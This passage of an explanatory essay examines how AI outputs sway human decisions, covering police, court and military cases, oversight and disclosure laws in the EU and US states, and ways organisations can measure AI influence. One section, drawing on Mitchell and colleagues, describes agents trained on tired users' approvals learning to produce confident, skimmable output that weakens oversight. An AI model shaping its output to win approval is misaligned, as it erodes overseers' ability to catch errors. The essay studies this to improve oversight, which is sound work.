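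Neither finding shows that an AI changed anyone's judgment. A person can pick up "delve" from a chatbot, or from a colleague who uses one, without changing any of her opinions. Reviews are more closely tied to a decision, but one reviewer might read a paper carefully, decide to reject it, and have a chatbot turn his notes into paragraphs. Another might paste the same paper into a chatbot, ask what is wrong with it, and write up the answer in her own words. A detector would flag the first review and not the second, although the AI influenced only the second reviewer's verdict. She may also remember the criticisms as her own, as Zindulka's participants often did with AI ideas they had reworded.

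The first review may be harmful. Röttger and colleagues found that AI-written paragraphs made people seem more confident than their own writing did, so the conference's organisers might mistake a hesitant rejection for a firm one.

ICLR requires reviewers to disclose their use of language models and holds them responsible for the output. A detector can help enforce the disclosure rule, but it can't show how many verdicts would have been different without AI.

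### A football match that never took place

The authorities barred supporters of the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv from attending its November 2025 match against Aston Villa in Birmingham. West Midlands Police had prepared intelligence that contributed to the ban. It mentioned an earlier match between Maccabi Tel Aviv and West Ham that never took place.

Craig Guildford, the force's chief constable, appeared before Parliament's Home Affairs Committee on 6 January 2026, according to the committee's *Oral evidence* (2026). The Guardian's *West Midlands police chief apologises after AI error* (2026) reports that he had told MPs that the force did not use AI and that the mistake came from "one individual doing one Google search". The government had asked Sir Andy Cooke, the chief inspector of constabulary, to investigate. Commsrisk quotes Cooke's interim report, in which another interviewee confirmed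 that the match came from a search with Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant.

On 14 January, Guildford wrote to the committee to correct his evidence. The Spectator's Steerpike column quotes him as saying that he had "understood and been advised" that the source was a Google search, and that his belief was "honestly held". The home secretary, Shabana Mahmood, said the same day that she no longer had confidence in him. By 23 February, the committee was corresponding with an acting chief constable.

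According to Guildford, someone in the force had used Copilot, but the chief constable had been told something else. If that is accurate, it could have happened without anyone's memory failing in the way Zindulka and colleagues describe. An organisation can lose track of an AI's role as information passes from one person to the next, and the person who has to explain the decision may never have seen the AI's output.

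It is also unclear whether the false match changed the decision. Computing's *West Midlands police admit AI error* describes the ban as only "partly informed" by Copilot. A comment piece in UnHerd (2026) argued that the admission strengthened allegations that the police had fabricated their case. If the force had already decided on a ban and was looking for evidence to support it, Copilot supplied a justification, and the fans would have been barred anyway.

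### Two withdrawn court rulings

In July 2025, Henry Wingate, a federal judge in Mississippi, issued an order pausing a state law against diversity programmes in public schools. The order misquoted the law and named people who had nothing to do with the case. Julien Neals, a federal judge in New Jersey, had issued a flawed opinion in an unrelated case the month before. Both judges withdrew their rulings after litigants pointed out errors, as the ABA Journal's *2 federal judges reveal AI use by staff members* reports.

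The public learned the cause only after Senator Charles Grassley, chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote to both judges on 6 October. In replies released on 23 October, Wingate said a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, and Neals said AI-generated text had appeared in his ruling. According to Bloomberg Government's *Judges’ AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* (2025), Neals blamed an intern, a law student whose school prohibited using AI in internships. Reuters' *2 federal judges say use of AI led to errors* (2025) reports that both judges said the rulings had not gone through their usual review.

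The judges answered for the rulings by explaining them, but both pointed to junior staff. This resembles Elish's moral crumple zone, except that the clerk and the intern had chosen to use the tools.

Judge Wingate's chambers now require a second, independent review of every draft and a printed copy of each case it cites, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges' Responses Owning Up to AI Use*. Judge Neals has banned his clerks and interns from drafting with AI. Printed copies will expose a case that doesn't exist, but they won't reveal that an AI summary written for a clerk left out the losing side's best argument, because every case in the draft will be real.

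The errors also don't show whether AI affected the outcome. Wingate might have paused the law even if his clerk hadn't used AI. Grassley wanted both judges to restore the original rulings to the public record, according to the committee's earlier release. Broadband Breakfast's *As Judges Admit AI Drafted Faulty Orders, Sen. Grassley Demands Oversight* reports Wingate's reply that leaving a flawed opinion there would be confusing. Without the originals, outsiders have a harder time comparing the AI-tainted reasoning with what replaced it.

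### The strike on a school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, missiles hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A UN mission reported 157 deaths and cited grounds to believe the US strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

The dispute over AI concerns Maven, a system that helps the US military find targets. EconoTimes cites a Bloomberg report that Maven recommended the school site as a target. Bloomberg's sources, who included officials involved in an internal Pentagon review, attributed the strike to flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staff cuts and over-reliance on AI. The Pentagon had still not published the review in late October. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), an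 article in a partisan newsletter, lists all four causes but names only AI in its headline.

David Petraeus, a retired US general, said on 23 October that AI had helped with targeting but that he believed a human made the final decision. Even if he is right, that shows very little about the AI's influence, because the Greenfields analysts also made every final decision themselves. The main question is whether officers would have chosen the same target without Maven's recommendation. They might have, since outdated images can also mislead a human analyst. To find out, investigators would need to know what the officers saw, in what order, and whether anyone had assessed the site independently, none of which is public.

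In September, The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026) reported that the US military had not officially acknowledged responsibility for the strike. It also reported that US Central Command had tightened its targeting procedures and was using AI more to verify intelligence. An AI check could catch an outdated image if it draws on newer data, but it could confirm the first system's mistake if it relies on the same data.

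Evidence from earlier operations doesn't resolve the dispute. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, finds no evidence that Maven made targeting more accurate or reduced harm. This fairly challenges the system's advocates, but a rise in deaths doesn't prove that Maven caused the increase, because the number and type of strikes may also have changed.

### Why known cases are a biased sample

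The police and court cases became public because an AI had made errors that outsiders could check. Anyone can look up whether a match took place, and a lawyer will notice an order that names people unconnected to the case. Other people, including opposing lawyers and members of Parliament, also had strong reasons to examine these documents. The Minab strike drew attention because of the deaths, and the public knows about Maven's possible part in it largely because officials talked to reporters.

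Most AI influence doesn't leave a false statement for anyone to find. If Copilot had named a real match with real disorder and left out ten peaceful ones, everything in the police file would have been true. MPs would have had no reason to ask about AI, and the chief constable could have kept believing that his staff had used Google.

The number of known cases is a poor guide to the amount of influence. Suppose AI suggestions change 1,000 decisions in a year, 2% of those suggestions contain an invented fact, and somebody notices half of the inventions. The public hears about 1,000 × 0.02 × 0.5 = 10 cases. A few years later, AI changes 4,000 decisions a year, but better models have reduced the rate of invented facts to 0.5%. If half are still noticed, the public again hears about 4,000 × 0.005 × 0.5 = 10 cases, even though influence has quadrupled.

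The bias also hides AI's benefits. If Copilot had corrected a mistake in the police intelligence, nobody would have called an inquiry, so a list of scandals can't show whether AI makes decisions worse on balance. Employers who rely on such a list may also choose the wrong safeguards. Checking citations and match records is worthwhile, but it catches only the kind of error that made the earlier cases public.

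## What the law asks of human oversight and disclosure

Several laws apply only if an AI had enough influence on a human decision. For example, whether a rejected job applicant is entitled to an explanation may depend on how much the AI's output influenced the decision. Legislators and courts have defined "enough" differently. Some of the laws had not taken effect by December 2026.

| Rule | What it covers | Status in December 2026 |
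|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 (EU) | Decisions based "solely" on automated processing, including a score that somebody else "draws strongly" on | In force |
| Local Law 144 (New York City) | Tools that "substantially assist or replace" an employer's discretion in hiring and promotion | In force |
| Automated decision rules (California) | Tools that "substantially replace" human decision-making | Start on 1 January 2027 |
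| Senate Bill 26-189 (Colorado) | Tools that "materially influence" a decision about a person | Starts on 1 January 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 14 (EU) | Human oversight of high-risk AI systems | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 50(4) (EU) | AI-generated text that informs the public | In force since August 2026 |
| Senate Bill 524 (California) | Police reports that an AI wrote in full or in part | In force since January 2026 |

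### Credit scores and the SCHUFA ruling

The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that seriously affect people, such as refusals of credit. A lender might try to avoid the restriction by having an employee sign each refusal. The EU's Court of Justice dealt with a similar problem in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scores people on how likely they are to repay their debts. After a lender turned down an applicant with a poor score, SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied the score and that the lender had made the decision.

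The court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the court as saying there would otherwise be "a lacuna in legal protection". The law firm TLT explains that SCHUFA would then not have had to tell the applicant how the score worked, and the bank couldn't have, because it didn't know.

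Verfassungsblog (2023), a website on constitutional law, points out that the ruling rested on the German court's factual finding that a low score led to refusal "in almost all cases". The ruling didn't depend on what any bank employee remembered or admitted, so a court can establish an algorithm's influence from a pattern across many decisions.

But the pattern is imperfect evidence of influence, because people can agree with a score without being influenced by it. Suppose a bank refuses 97 of every 100 applicants with low scores. Its staff might have refused 90 of them anyway because of the same missed payments that lowered their scores. The score would then have changed only seven decisions. The test can also miss real influence. Judges' decisions in Dane County shifted by roughly 12 percentage points with the algorithm's recommendation, which means it changed about one decision in eight.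 Influence of that size matters to the people affected, but it falls well short of settling "almost all cases".

### New York and California

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers who use a covered hiring tool to commission a yearly bias audit, publish a summary of it and notify candidates. Under the city's rules, a tool substantially assists or replaces discretion only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached another way.

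This works if the employer has a written formula that gives the AI's score 60% of the marks. The manager who reads a summary and then a CV has no such formula, and she is badly placed to judge whether the AI's 6 influenced her more than anything in the CV. Yet the employer has to settle that question to know whether the law applies. Lucas Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, checked 391 employers and found that 18 had published an audit and 13 had posted a notice. They couldn't tell how many of the rest were breaking the law, because an employer may have decided that its tool fell outside the definition.

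California looks at the human's situation instead of how much weight the output carries. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC* that a tool substantially replaces human decision-making only if a business uses its output without "human involvement". A human is involved if she knows how to interpret and use the output, reviews and analyses it along with any other relevant information, and has the authority to make or change the decision.

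A business can arrange all of this in advance and prove it with training records and job descriptions, which is an advantage over New York's test. But a reviewer can meet every condition and still decide the way the AI leans, as the Greenfields analysts usually did. If a company's hiring managers did the same, California's rules would treat the decisions as human ones, and the company would not have to give applicants the notices or rights that the rules require for automated decisions.

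### Colorado's presumption

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 but never put it into effect. Governor Jared Polis signed a narrower replacement on 14 May 2026, though a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI could still delay it (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026). Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, an output materially influences a decision if it is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. The industry group CCIA (2026) complained that this threshold is much lower than California's.

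The law left the state's attorney general to clarify how to establish such influence. The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) proposed a presumption that would not require asking decision-makers what had influenced them. The state would presume that an AI's recommendation or score influenced a decision if that output concerned the person in question, the decision-maker reviewed it before deciding, and the decision was consistent with it.

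The notice included two versions of the evidence an employer could use to rebut the presumption. The first listed proof that the decision-maker recorded an independent judgment before she could see the output. The second concerned whether she reviewed substantial other information that supported the outcome and had the authority and knowledge to decide on that basis.

The department chose the second version in its interim draft of 6 October and kept the presumption, according to *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026). Crenshaw, writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, objects that the presumption confuses correlation with causation. A trained reviewer who reaches the same conclusion as the tool on independent grounds would trigger the presumption.

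The objection is correct but incomplete. Suppose an employer would reject 60 of 100 applicants without AI. The AI recommends rejecting all 100, and the employer rejects 80. If none of the original 60 were accepted because of the AI, then the AI changed 20 decisions. The presumption covers all 80 rejections, so it is wrong about 60 of them.

But the employer can't say which 20 the AI changed either, and the applicants know even less. When nobody knows, the law has to decide who must produce evidence, and it makes sense to choose the party that sets up the software and keeps the records. Crenshaw would drop the matching requirement and ask instead whether the reviewer had authority, examined other information and could have rejected the output. These facts show that the reviewer could have disagreed with the AI, but not that it didn't influence her.

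The version the department chose has the same weakness. An employer whose managers work as the Greenfields analysts did could rebut the presumption in nearly every case. The version it did not choose required much better evidence. If a manager writes "8" before she opens the summary and "6" afterwards, the file shows that her view changed and when. The interim draft still accepts "other contemporaneous evidence", so an employer may offer such a record but has less need to create one.

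Colorado also excludes tools used solely to summarise, draft or present information for human review. The AI summary in the hiring example included a suggested score of 6, so the employer couldn't claim that the tool only summarised. If the employer deleted the score and kept "personable but thin on technical experience", the tool might fall outside the law. The draft rules treat any "opinion, characterization, or non-objective conclusion" as an inference, so an applicant's lawyer could argue that the law still covers it. Wang's shoppers changed their ratings after reading summaries that contained no score.

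The law also mostly wouldn't cover the doctor who read an AI note suggesting pneumonia. It exempts most health-care providers from its main duties and requires them to give patients only a general notice that they use such technology.

When the law applies and a decision goes against someone, the employer or other user of the tool has 30 days to describe the part the tool played. The August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) would also require a description of any human reviewer's role. In one of the draft's examples, an employer tells a candidate that the AI's score counted equally with the interviewers' scores. That describes the formula accurately, but if the interviewers saw the AI's score before giving their own, the AI had more influence than the formula suggests.

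In discrimination cases, Colorado divides fault between the maker of an AI tool and the organisation that used it. The maker is liable only if its tool materially influenced the decision, so a manager who sincerely misremembers the AI's idea as her own could protect the maker by saying so.

### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, ignore or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of the tendency to rely on the output automatically or too much, which the article calls automation bias. Article 26 requires organisations using such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

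These duties were due to start in August 2026, but EU negotiators agreed in May to delay the Act. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) lists that agreement among the reasons Colorado rethought its own law. The EU amendment came into force in July, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). It moved the start to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, credit and public benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

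People can know about automation bias and still be unable to tell when it is affecting them, which may be why warnings about biased autocomplete failed. The idea of relying "too much" on an AI also applies more clearly to its mistakes than to its preferences between two defensible options.

The Act has its own test of influence. Article 6 exempts a system from the high-risk duties if it poses no significant risk, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". A system can qualify if it performs only a preparatory task. The company selling the system makes this assessment itself, before customers have used the system on real cases. Systems that profile people can't qualify, so a tool that assesses job candidates would probably remain high-risk. A tool that prepares background notes on policy for officials might be exempt.

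Article 14 sets a stricter rule for facial recognition and similar systems that identify people at a distance. In most uses, nobody may act on a match until at least two people have separately confirmed it. This protects well against one person's carelessness but less well against the system's influence, because both people start from the match the system proposed, as the two managers started from the same summary.

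### Whether people can do the job

Ben Green argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that laws like these can make matters worse. He reviewed 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms and compared them with research on how people use algorithmic advice. The research gave little reason to think people can do what the policies expect, such as spotting an algorithm's mistakes and correcting for its biases.

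Green's second point is that when officials adopt such a policy anyway, the promise of a human overseer makes a questionable tool look safe enough to use. The agency can say that a person makes the decision, the vendor can say that its tool only advises, and the front-line worker is left to take the blame. Oversight policies can therefore create the moral crumple zones that Elish described. Green would require an agency, before using an algorithm, to justify bringing one into the decision at all and to produce evidence that its planned oversight works. The public or its representatives could then refuse.

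Green wrote mainly about tools that produce scores. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that AI agents make the overseer's job even harder. The user of an agent has to pursue her own goal while supervising the agent, which produces plans, explanations and requests for permission faster than she can read them. After approving dozens of requests, she stops paying close attention, which developers call approval fatigue. Because the agent usually proposes something before she has formed a view, its proposal becomes her starting point.

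They also expect the damage to accumulate, because people who let an agent do the work get less of the practice they need to recognise a bad result. Mitchell and colleagues summarise this as "oversight degrades the overseer". Lisanne Bainbridge described this "irony of automation" in 1983, writing about operators of automated industrial plants.

Their most original claim is that training agents on users' approvals could weaken oversight. Developers often treat a user's approval as a sign that the agent did well. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, agents trained on those approvals will learn to produce confident summaries that are easy to skim, which will make the next round of oversight weaker.

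The evidence for these claims varies in strength. Approval fatigue and the effect of seeing a proposal first have reasonable support. Much of the evidence on lost skills comes from ordinary AI use and from developers describing their own experience, so it doesn't show that *overseeing* AI causes the harm. The training loop is a plausible prediction, which Mitchell and colleagues themselves call "potential". They also consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, and answer that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that a person has to authorise while it works. That is a good reason to expect adaptation to be harder, but it doesn't show that people will fail to adapt.

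Green may have shown only what happens when oversight is badly arranged. A person with enough time, real authority and information that didn't come from the AI may do much better. The bail studies give this some support. Judges in Dane County, who decided at hearings, followed their tool less closely than judges in Kentucky, who decided within minutes by phone. But a state law also backed the Kentucky tool's recommendation, which may explain part of the difference.

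Mitchell and colleagues also believe oversight can work, and they list ways to support it. Overseers could record their own view before seeing the agent's, or choose whether to see it at all. Employers could rotate staff, schedule breaks, drop targets that reward fast approval, and keep anyone who benefits from an approval from granting it. They could also plant known errors in an agent's output to see whether overseers catch them. This would reveal inattention, but not influence over a choice between two sound options. Some of the monitoring would amount to workplace surveillance, as Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge, and managers might reuse the data to judge performance.

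Under Colorado law, a person who gets an adverse decision can ask for "meaningful human review". A trained reviewer with the power to overrule the decision must consider the primary evidence and "does not default to the system output". But the organisation has to offer this review only where "commercially reasonable". The definition sets no minimum time for the review and doesn't require the reviewer to look at the evidence before the AI's output. It would also be hard to prove that a reviewer had defaulted, because one who agrees with the AI in every case might be deferring to it, or the AI might be right. Telling the two apart would take something like random audits.

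Time, authority and independent information are not quite enough to ensure that an overseer's judgment is independent. The Greenfields analysts had all three and still mostly followed their agent. These conditions make an overseer more likely to catch a mistake, but they offer less assurance that her judgment is independent. A law needs that independence if it relies on two people reaching the same view separately, or on a human's reasons being her own.

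### Disclosure of AI-written text

Disclosure rules are simpler to apply, because it is easier to find out whether an AI wrote a paragraph than whether it changed someone's mind. Article 50(4) of the AI Act requires organisations to disclose that text is AI-generated when they publish it to inform the public on matters of public interest. They are exempt if a person has reviewed the text or exercised editorial control over it, and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it.

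There are sensible reasons for the exception. A named publisher gives readers someone to hold to account, and readers would soon ignore labels if newspapers had to put them on every article a chatbot had tidied up. Labels also do little to make AI-written arguments less persuasive. But the exception assumes that reviewing a text makes it the reviewer's own. The writers in Röttger's study readily approved AI paragraphs that overstated their own political opinions. An editor who approved an AI-written article on housing policy just as readily would owe readers no disclosure. The publisher would remain accountable for the article, but readers would not learn that an AI had chosen its arguments.

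California has stricter rules for police reports. Senate Bill 524, which Governor Gavin Newsom approved in October 2025, requires officers to disclose on the report that an AI wrote some or all of it, even though a human has reviewed it. The police must also keep the first AI draft as long as the final report. According to the EFF, a digital rights group that supported the bill, this lets judges and defence lawyers see which parts the officer wrote and which the software wrote. The law firm Liebert Cassidy Whitmore says that the software must also log who used it, who edited the report and which video footage it drew on, and that an AI draft doesn't count as the officer's statement.

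The draft is valuable because it doesn't depend on anyone's memory. After a few months an officer may not be able to say which sentences were hers, just as Zindulka's participants often couldn't after six days, but a defence lawyer can compare the draft with the final report. The comparison shows only what the officer changed. If "lunged" appears in both, the officer may have remembered the suspect lunging, or she may have read the word and accepted it. To find out which, the lawyer would need the officer's own account from before she read the draft, and the law doesn't require one.

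Other disclosure rules rely on people's word, with no record to check it against. In 2023 Brantley Starr, a federal judge in Texas, began requiring lawyers to certify either that generative AI would draft no part of their filings or that a human would check whatever it drafted. The ICLR conference also relies on reviewers to say whether they used a language model. A certificate gives a lawyer a reason to check her citations and makes it easier to punish her if she lies. But she can't disclose influence she never noticed, and Starr's certificate covers only drafting, so a lawyer who took her whole argument from a chatbot but wrote the filing herself could sign it truthfully.

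### One decision under each rule

An official at a public agency is deciding whether to appoint an applicant as a building inspector. An AI has prepared a one-page briefing on her application, which describes her site experience as limited and ends with "Recommendation: do not appoint". He reads the briefing, closes it, reads her application, and writes a rejection in his own words. Without the briefing, he would have appointed her. When she asks why she was rejected, he says she lacks site experience, and he believes he worked that out from her application.

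No single place has all of these rules, so for each rule, the table places the same facts somewhere that rule applies, such as a company in California or a police station.

| Rule | Does it apply? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Possibly | The agency may "draw strongly" on the briefings if its decisions nearly always follow them, but one rejection can't show this |
| Local Law 144 | Probably not | Nothing shows that the recommendation outweighed the application, and he had no earlier conclusion for it to overrule |
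| California's automated decision rules | No | He understood the briefing, read the application and could have appointed her |
| Colorado's Senate Bill 26-189 | At first | He read a recommendation about her and his decision matched it, but the employer can probably rebut the presumption because he also read the application |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Probably, from December 2027 | Tools that assess job applicants are high-risk, but he was able to reject the advice, which is most of what the article requires |
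| AI Act, Article 50(4) | No | He wrote the text himself, and the agency didn't publish it to inform the public |
| Senate Bill 524 | No | An officer who reads an AI summary and writes her own report has used no AI-written text |
| Judge Starr's certificate | Yes, but it discloses nothing | A lawyer in his position could truthfully certify that AI drafted none of the filing |

Small changes to the facts alter these answers without changing the AI's influence. If the agency removed the last line of the briefing, Colorado's presumption might no longer apply, even though the remark about site experience could have been enough to change his mind. If a police officer reached her own conclusion and then let the software phrase one sentence of it, Senate Bill 524 would require disclosure, even though the AI influenced only the wording.

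A record of the official's first view would change the result in Colorado. If he had written "appoint" before he opened the briefing, the agency would struggle to argue that the recommendation played no real part in the rejection. This gives the agency a reason not to ask him to record his view first. Colorado requires organisations to keep the records they need to show they complied with the law, but it doesn't require them to record what a person thought before reading the AI's advice.

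## How an organisation can measure AI influence on its decisions

An agency can't reliably measure how often AI briefings change its officials' decisions by asking them, because they may not notice the influence. The official who turned down the building inspector, for example, would sincerely say that the briefing made no difference.

People seem to misjudge how often they will use AI. Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The efficiency-gain illusion*, gave 498 US adults four short tasks each, such as adding 27 and 56 or writing a thank-you note, with a chatbot just below the answer box. They used the chatbot on 47% of the tasks. A separate group, who only said how they would prefer to do such tasks, chose AI for 33%. The gap was wider for the easier versions of the tasks (38% against 20%).

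These figures measure AI use, not influence. Yu and colleagues counted anybody who typed at least one prompt as having used AI, including people who were curious or wanted to double-check an answer, but the official changed his decision without typing a prompt. Because the two groups contained different people, the study can't show that any individual was wrong about themselves, and stating a preference isn't quite the same as making a prediction. Still, an employer who surveys staff about their AI use may underestimate it even if nobody has a reason to hide anything.

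Herdağdelen and colleagues call for "ways to measure deferral" in the summary of their trial. An organisation can measure AI influence without relying on people to know what influenced them. It can record their judgments before they see the AI's output, vary that output at random, keep logs, or compare their reasons with the AI's arguments.

### Recording a judgment before the AI's output appears

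Suppose a company's hiring software hides the AI summary until the manager has read the CV and entered a rating. It then displays the summary, lets her change the rating, and stores both ratings. This turns her ordinary work into a judge-advisor experiment, which lets the company calculate how much weight she gives to the AI's advice.

Tsuchiya and Baba used this sequence with their online workers, who also rated their confidence before and after the advice. A company should collect these confidence ratings too. If the manager enters an 8 and the AI also suggests an 8, she has no reason to change her rating, but a jump in her confidence would show that the summary affected her.

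The company can use the two ratings to see whether a person's view of a candidate changed, and so which decisions to look at again. Comparing group averages would not show these individual changes.

But a manager who has written down an 8 may stick to it, so her shifts probably understate the AI's influence on colleagues who read the summary first. Busy managers may also type a 5 for everyone and enter their real rating afterwards, which would make the AI look more influential than it is. The company could catch some of these placeholder ratings by checking whether the manager opened the CV before entering her first rating.

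Gradual influence is harder to detect. After a year of using the summary tool, a manager might rate people as the tool does even without looking at it, much as the judgments of Glickman and Sharot's participants drifted towards those of a biased AI. Her ratings with and without the tool would then match.

The method also works poorly with agents. An analyst can't record which measure of productivity she prefers if she doesn't yet know that there is a choice.

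### Why judgments need a baseline

A manager who lowers her rating from 8 to 6 may have changed her mind for reasons unrelated to the AI. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (Zhang, Wang and Chen, 2025), 63 researchers at Duke University rated a research idea from 0 to 10, then rated it again, typically about three weeks later. They did not know that an idea would come up twice. Their ratings rose by 0.44 of a point on average, which could be chance (the margin of error runs from −0.12 to 1.01).

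Individual ratings were much less stable than the average. Zhang and colleagues put the typical error in a single rating at 1.585 points. A change between two ratings contains the error of both, so the smallest change that stands out from the noise at the usual 95% level is

1.96 × √2 × 1.585 ≈ 4.4 points

By that standard, a rating that fell from 8 to 6 over three weeks would be normal. Ratings a few minutes apart should be steadier because the manager remembers her first one, but a second look at a CV can also change her mind.

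The company can measure this by asking managers to reconsider some candidates without seeing the summary. Suppose their ratings move towards the summary's score by an average of 0.3 points when it is hidden and 1.1 points when they see it. The AI then accounts for the 0.8-point difference.

An organisation also needs a baseline to tell whether an AI tool has improved anything. Zhang and colleagues used the first round of ratings to tune an AI system that picked research ideas for each scientist. Its new picks scored 0.29 of a point higher than the old ones, but the score for the repeated idea, which had not changed, rose by 0.44. After the researchers subtracted each person's own shift, no improvement remained. They recommend including repeated, unchanged items in every round of ratings.

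### Varying the AI's output at random

The company could hide the summary for a random half of candidates, as Dane County did with its risk tool. Or it could randomise which option the AI favours, as in the Greenfields trial. Either way, the company compares managers' decisions without asking them anything, so it can detect influence that they never noticed, now regard as their own thinking, or prefer not to report.

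When a company tests the tool by hiding summaries from some managers, opposite effects can cancel out. If summaries raise half of the candidates' ratings by a point and lower the other half by a point, the average will be the same with and without them, and the company may conclude that the tool has no effect. To avoid this, the software should write a summary for every candidate, even when nobody will see it. The company can then compare, for candidates with unfavourable summaries, the ratings of managers who read them with the ratings of those who didn't. Randomising the lean also avoids the problem, because the flip rate counts movement in each direction separately.

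Both versions can miss habits that carry over from one case to the next. In another experiment, Yu and colleagues required some people to use AI for two tasks and others to work alone. When both groups could then choose whether to use AI, the first used it on 44.5% of tasks and the second on 27.7%. A manager who has read nine summaries may therefore approach the tenth candidate differently even if the software hides that candidate's summary.

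Medical researchers have used a variant that plants errors in the AI's advice. *When you work with intelligent machines* (Bihorac, 2026) describes a trial by Ihsan Qazi and colleagues in which 44 physicians worked through six written cases and could consult an AI. For half of the physicians, three of the AI's suggestions contained deliberate mistakes. That group averaged 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for those given accurate suggestions, although everyone had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its answers. In a 2023 study led by Sarah Jabbour, 457 US clinicians became 11.3 percentage points less accurate than their unaided baseline when they saw systematically biased AI predictions.

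Planted errors show only whether people catch mistakes. A hospital can use them only on test cases, because it can't put a false diagnosis in a real patient's record.

### How many decisions a random audit needs

Suppose the company suspects that managers invite 60% of borderline candidates when the AI leans towards inviting them and 40% when it leans against, a flip rate of 20 points. Chance could produce a gap of that size in a small sample, or hide a real one. Researchers usually accept a 5% risk of finding an effect that doesn't exist and want an 80% chance, called *power*, of detecting one that does. The number of decisions needed in each arm (that is, with each lean) is roughly

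n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% power, while p₁ and p₂ are the two shares of candidates invited. With 0.6 and 0.4, this gives

n = 7.84 × (0.24 + 0.24) / 0.04 ≈ 94.1

So the company needs about 95 decisions per arm, or 190 in total. To detect a smaller flip rate, such as 10 points (55% against 45%), it would need about 390 per arm.

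This assumes that the decisions are independent, as they would be if 190 managers made one each. More often a few managers make many decisions, and ten decisions by one lenient manager contain less information than ten by different people. If each manager gets the same lean every time, the company has to multiply the sample by

1 + (m − 1) × r

where *m* is the number of decisions per manager and *r* is the correlation between decisions by the same manager. With ten decisions each and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1.9, and the company needs about 181 decisions per arm instead of 95. Flipping a new coin for every decision reduces this penalty, because a lenient manager then adds to both arms. The company still needs a reasonable number of managers, since some will follow the AI more than others.

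Many employers make too few decisions for this kind of audit. With 20 decisions per arm, an audit would miss a flip rate of 20 points about three times in four, so finding no influence would be weak evidence that there was none. The firm that sells the tool could pool decisions from many customers, though it has an obvious conflict of interest.

### Logs, and who introduced each aim

A log of prompts, AI drafts and edits can show that an idea came from an AI when a manager remembers it as her own. The simplest analysis is to count how much of the AI's text remains in the final document, but this misses ideas that have been reworded. Kim, Mindel and colleagues (2026), in *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions*, give the example of a student who types every word of an essay after a chatbot has proposed its central thesis. Another student might dictate every aim and use the chatbot as a typist.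 A count of AI-written words would understate the AI's influence on the first student's essay and overstate it on the second's.

Their tool, CoTrace, instead tracks who introduced each goal. It treats a goal as a desired outcome plus a set of requirements small enough to check one by one. For a day in Manhattan, the outcome is an itinerary, and one requirement might be a rest stop after lunch. A language model analyses the conversation in four steps:

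1. It identifies the outcomes and splits each message into single actions, such as making a request or supplying code.
2. It lists the requirements and records which action created, revised or deleted each one.
3. It judges whether each earlier action influenced a requirement directly, indirectly or not at all.
4. It adds up these influence scores for the human and for the AI.

Suppose a manager asks a chatbot to write an advert for a site engineer, and the chatbot adds "at least five years' experience". CoTrace would credit her with the advert and the AI with the five-year requirement. If the chatbot had asked whether candidates need experience of running a team, and she had said yes, CoTrace would credit her with creating that requirement and the AI with indirectly influencing it.

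Kim and colleagues applied the tool to 638 real conversations about programming, data analysis, writing and planning. The AI accounted for 11–26% of goal-shaping, depending on the type of task, but its share grew as goals became more specific. In data analysis, AI systems eventually introduced more requirements than users did. A low overall share can be misleading, because a detail such as a requirement for five years' experience may decide who gets an interview.

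Ten people then planned trips with an AI and rated each side's contribution from 1 to 5, before and after seeing CoTrace's analysis of their own conversation. Nine said the analysis helped them notice something they had missed. One agreed with the final plan but said, "I didn't necessarily make the micro decisions". Another resolved to write more specific prompts.

The ratings are less clear than these comments. Participants' ratings of how much they had done to *carry out* the task changed most, falling by 1.8 points. Their average rating of the AI's part in shaping the goals fell by 0.4, so the study doesn't show that people generally give an AI too little credit for its ideas. Individual ratings of that part moved by 1.6 points on average, some up and some down. The study also had no comparison group. An AI-written account of who contributed what can itself influence people, and Kim and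 colleagues acknowledge that participants may have anchored on the scores in front of them.

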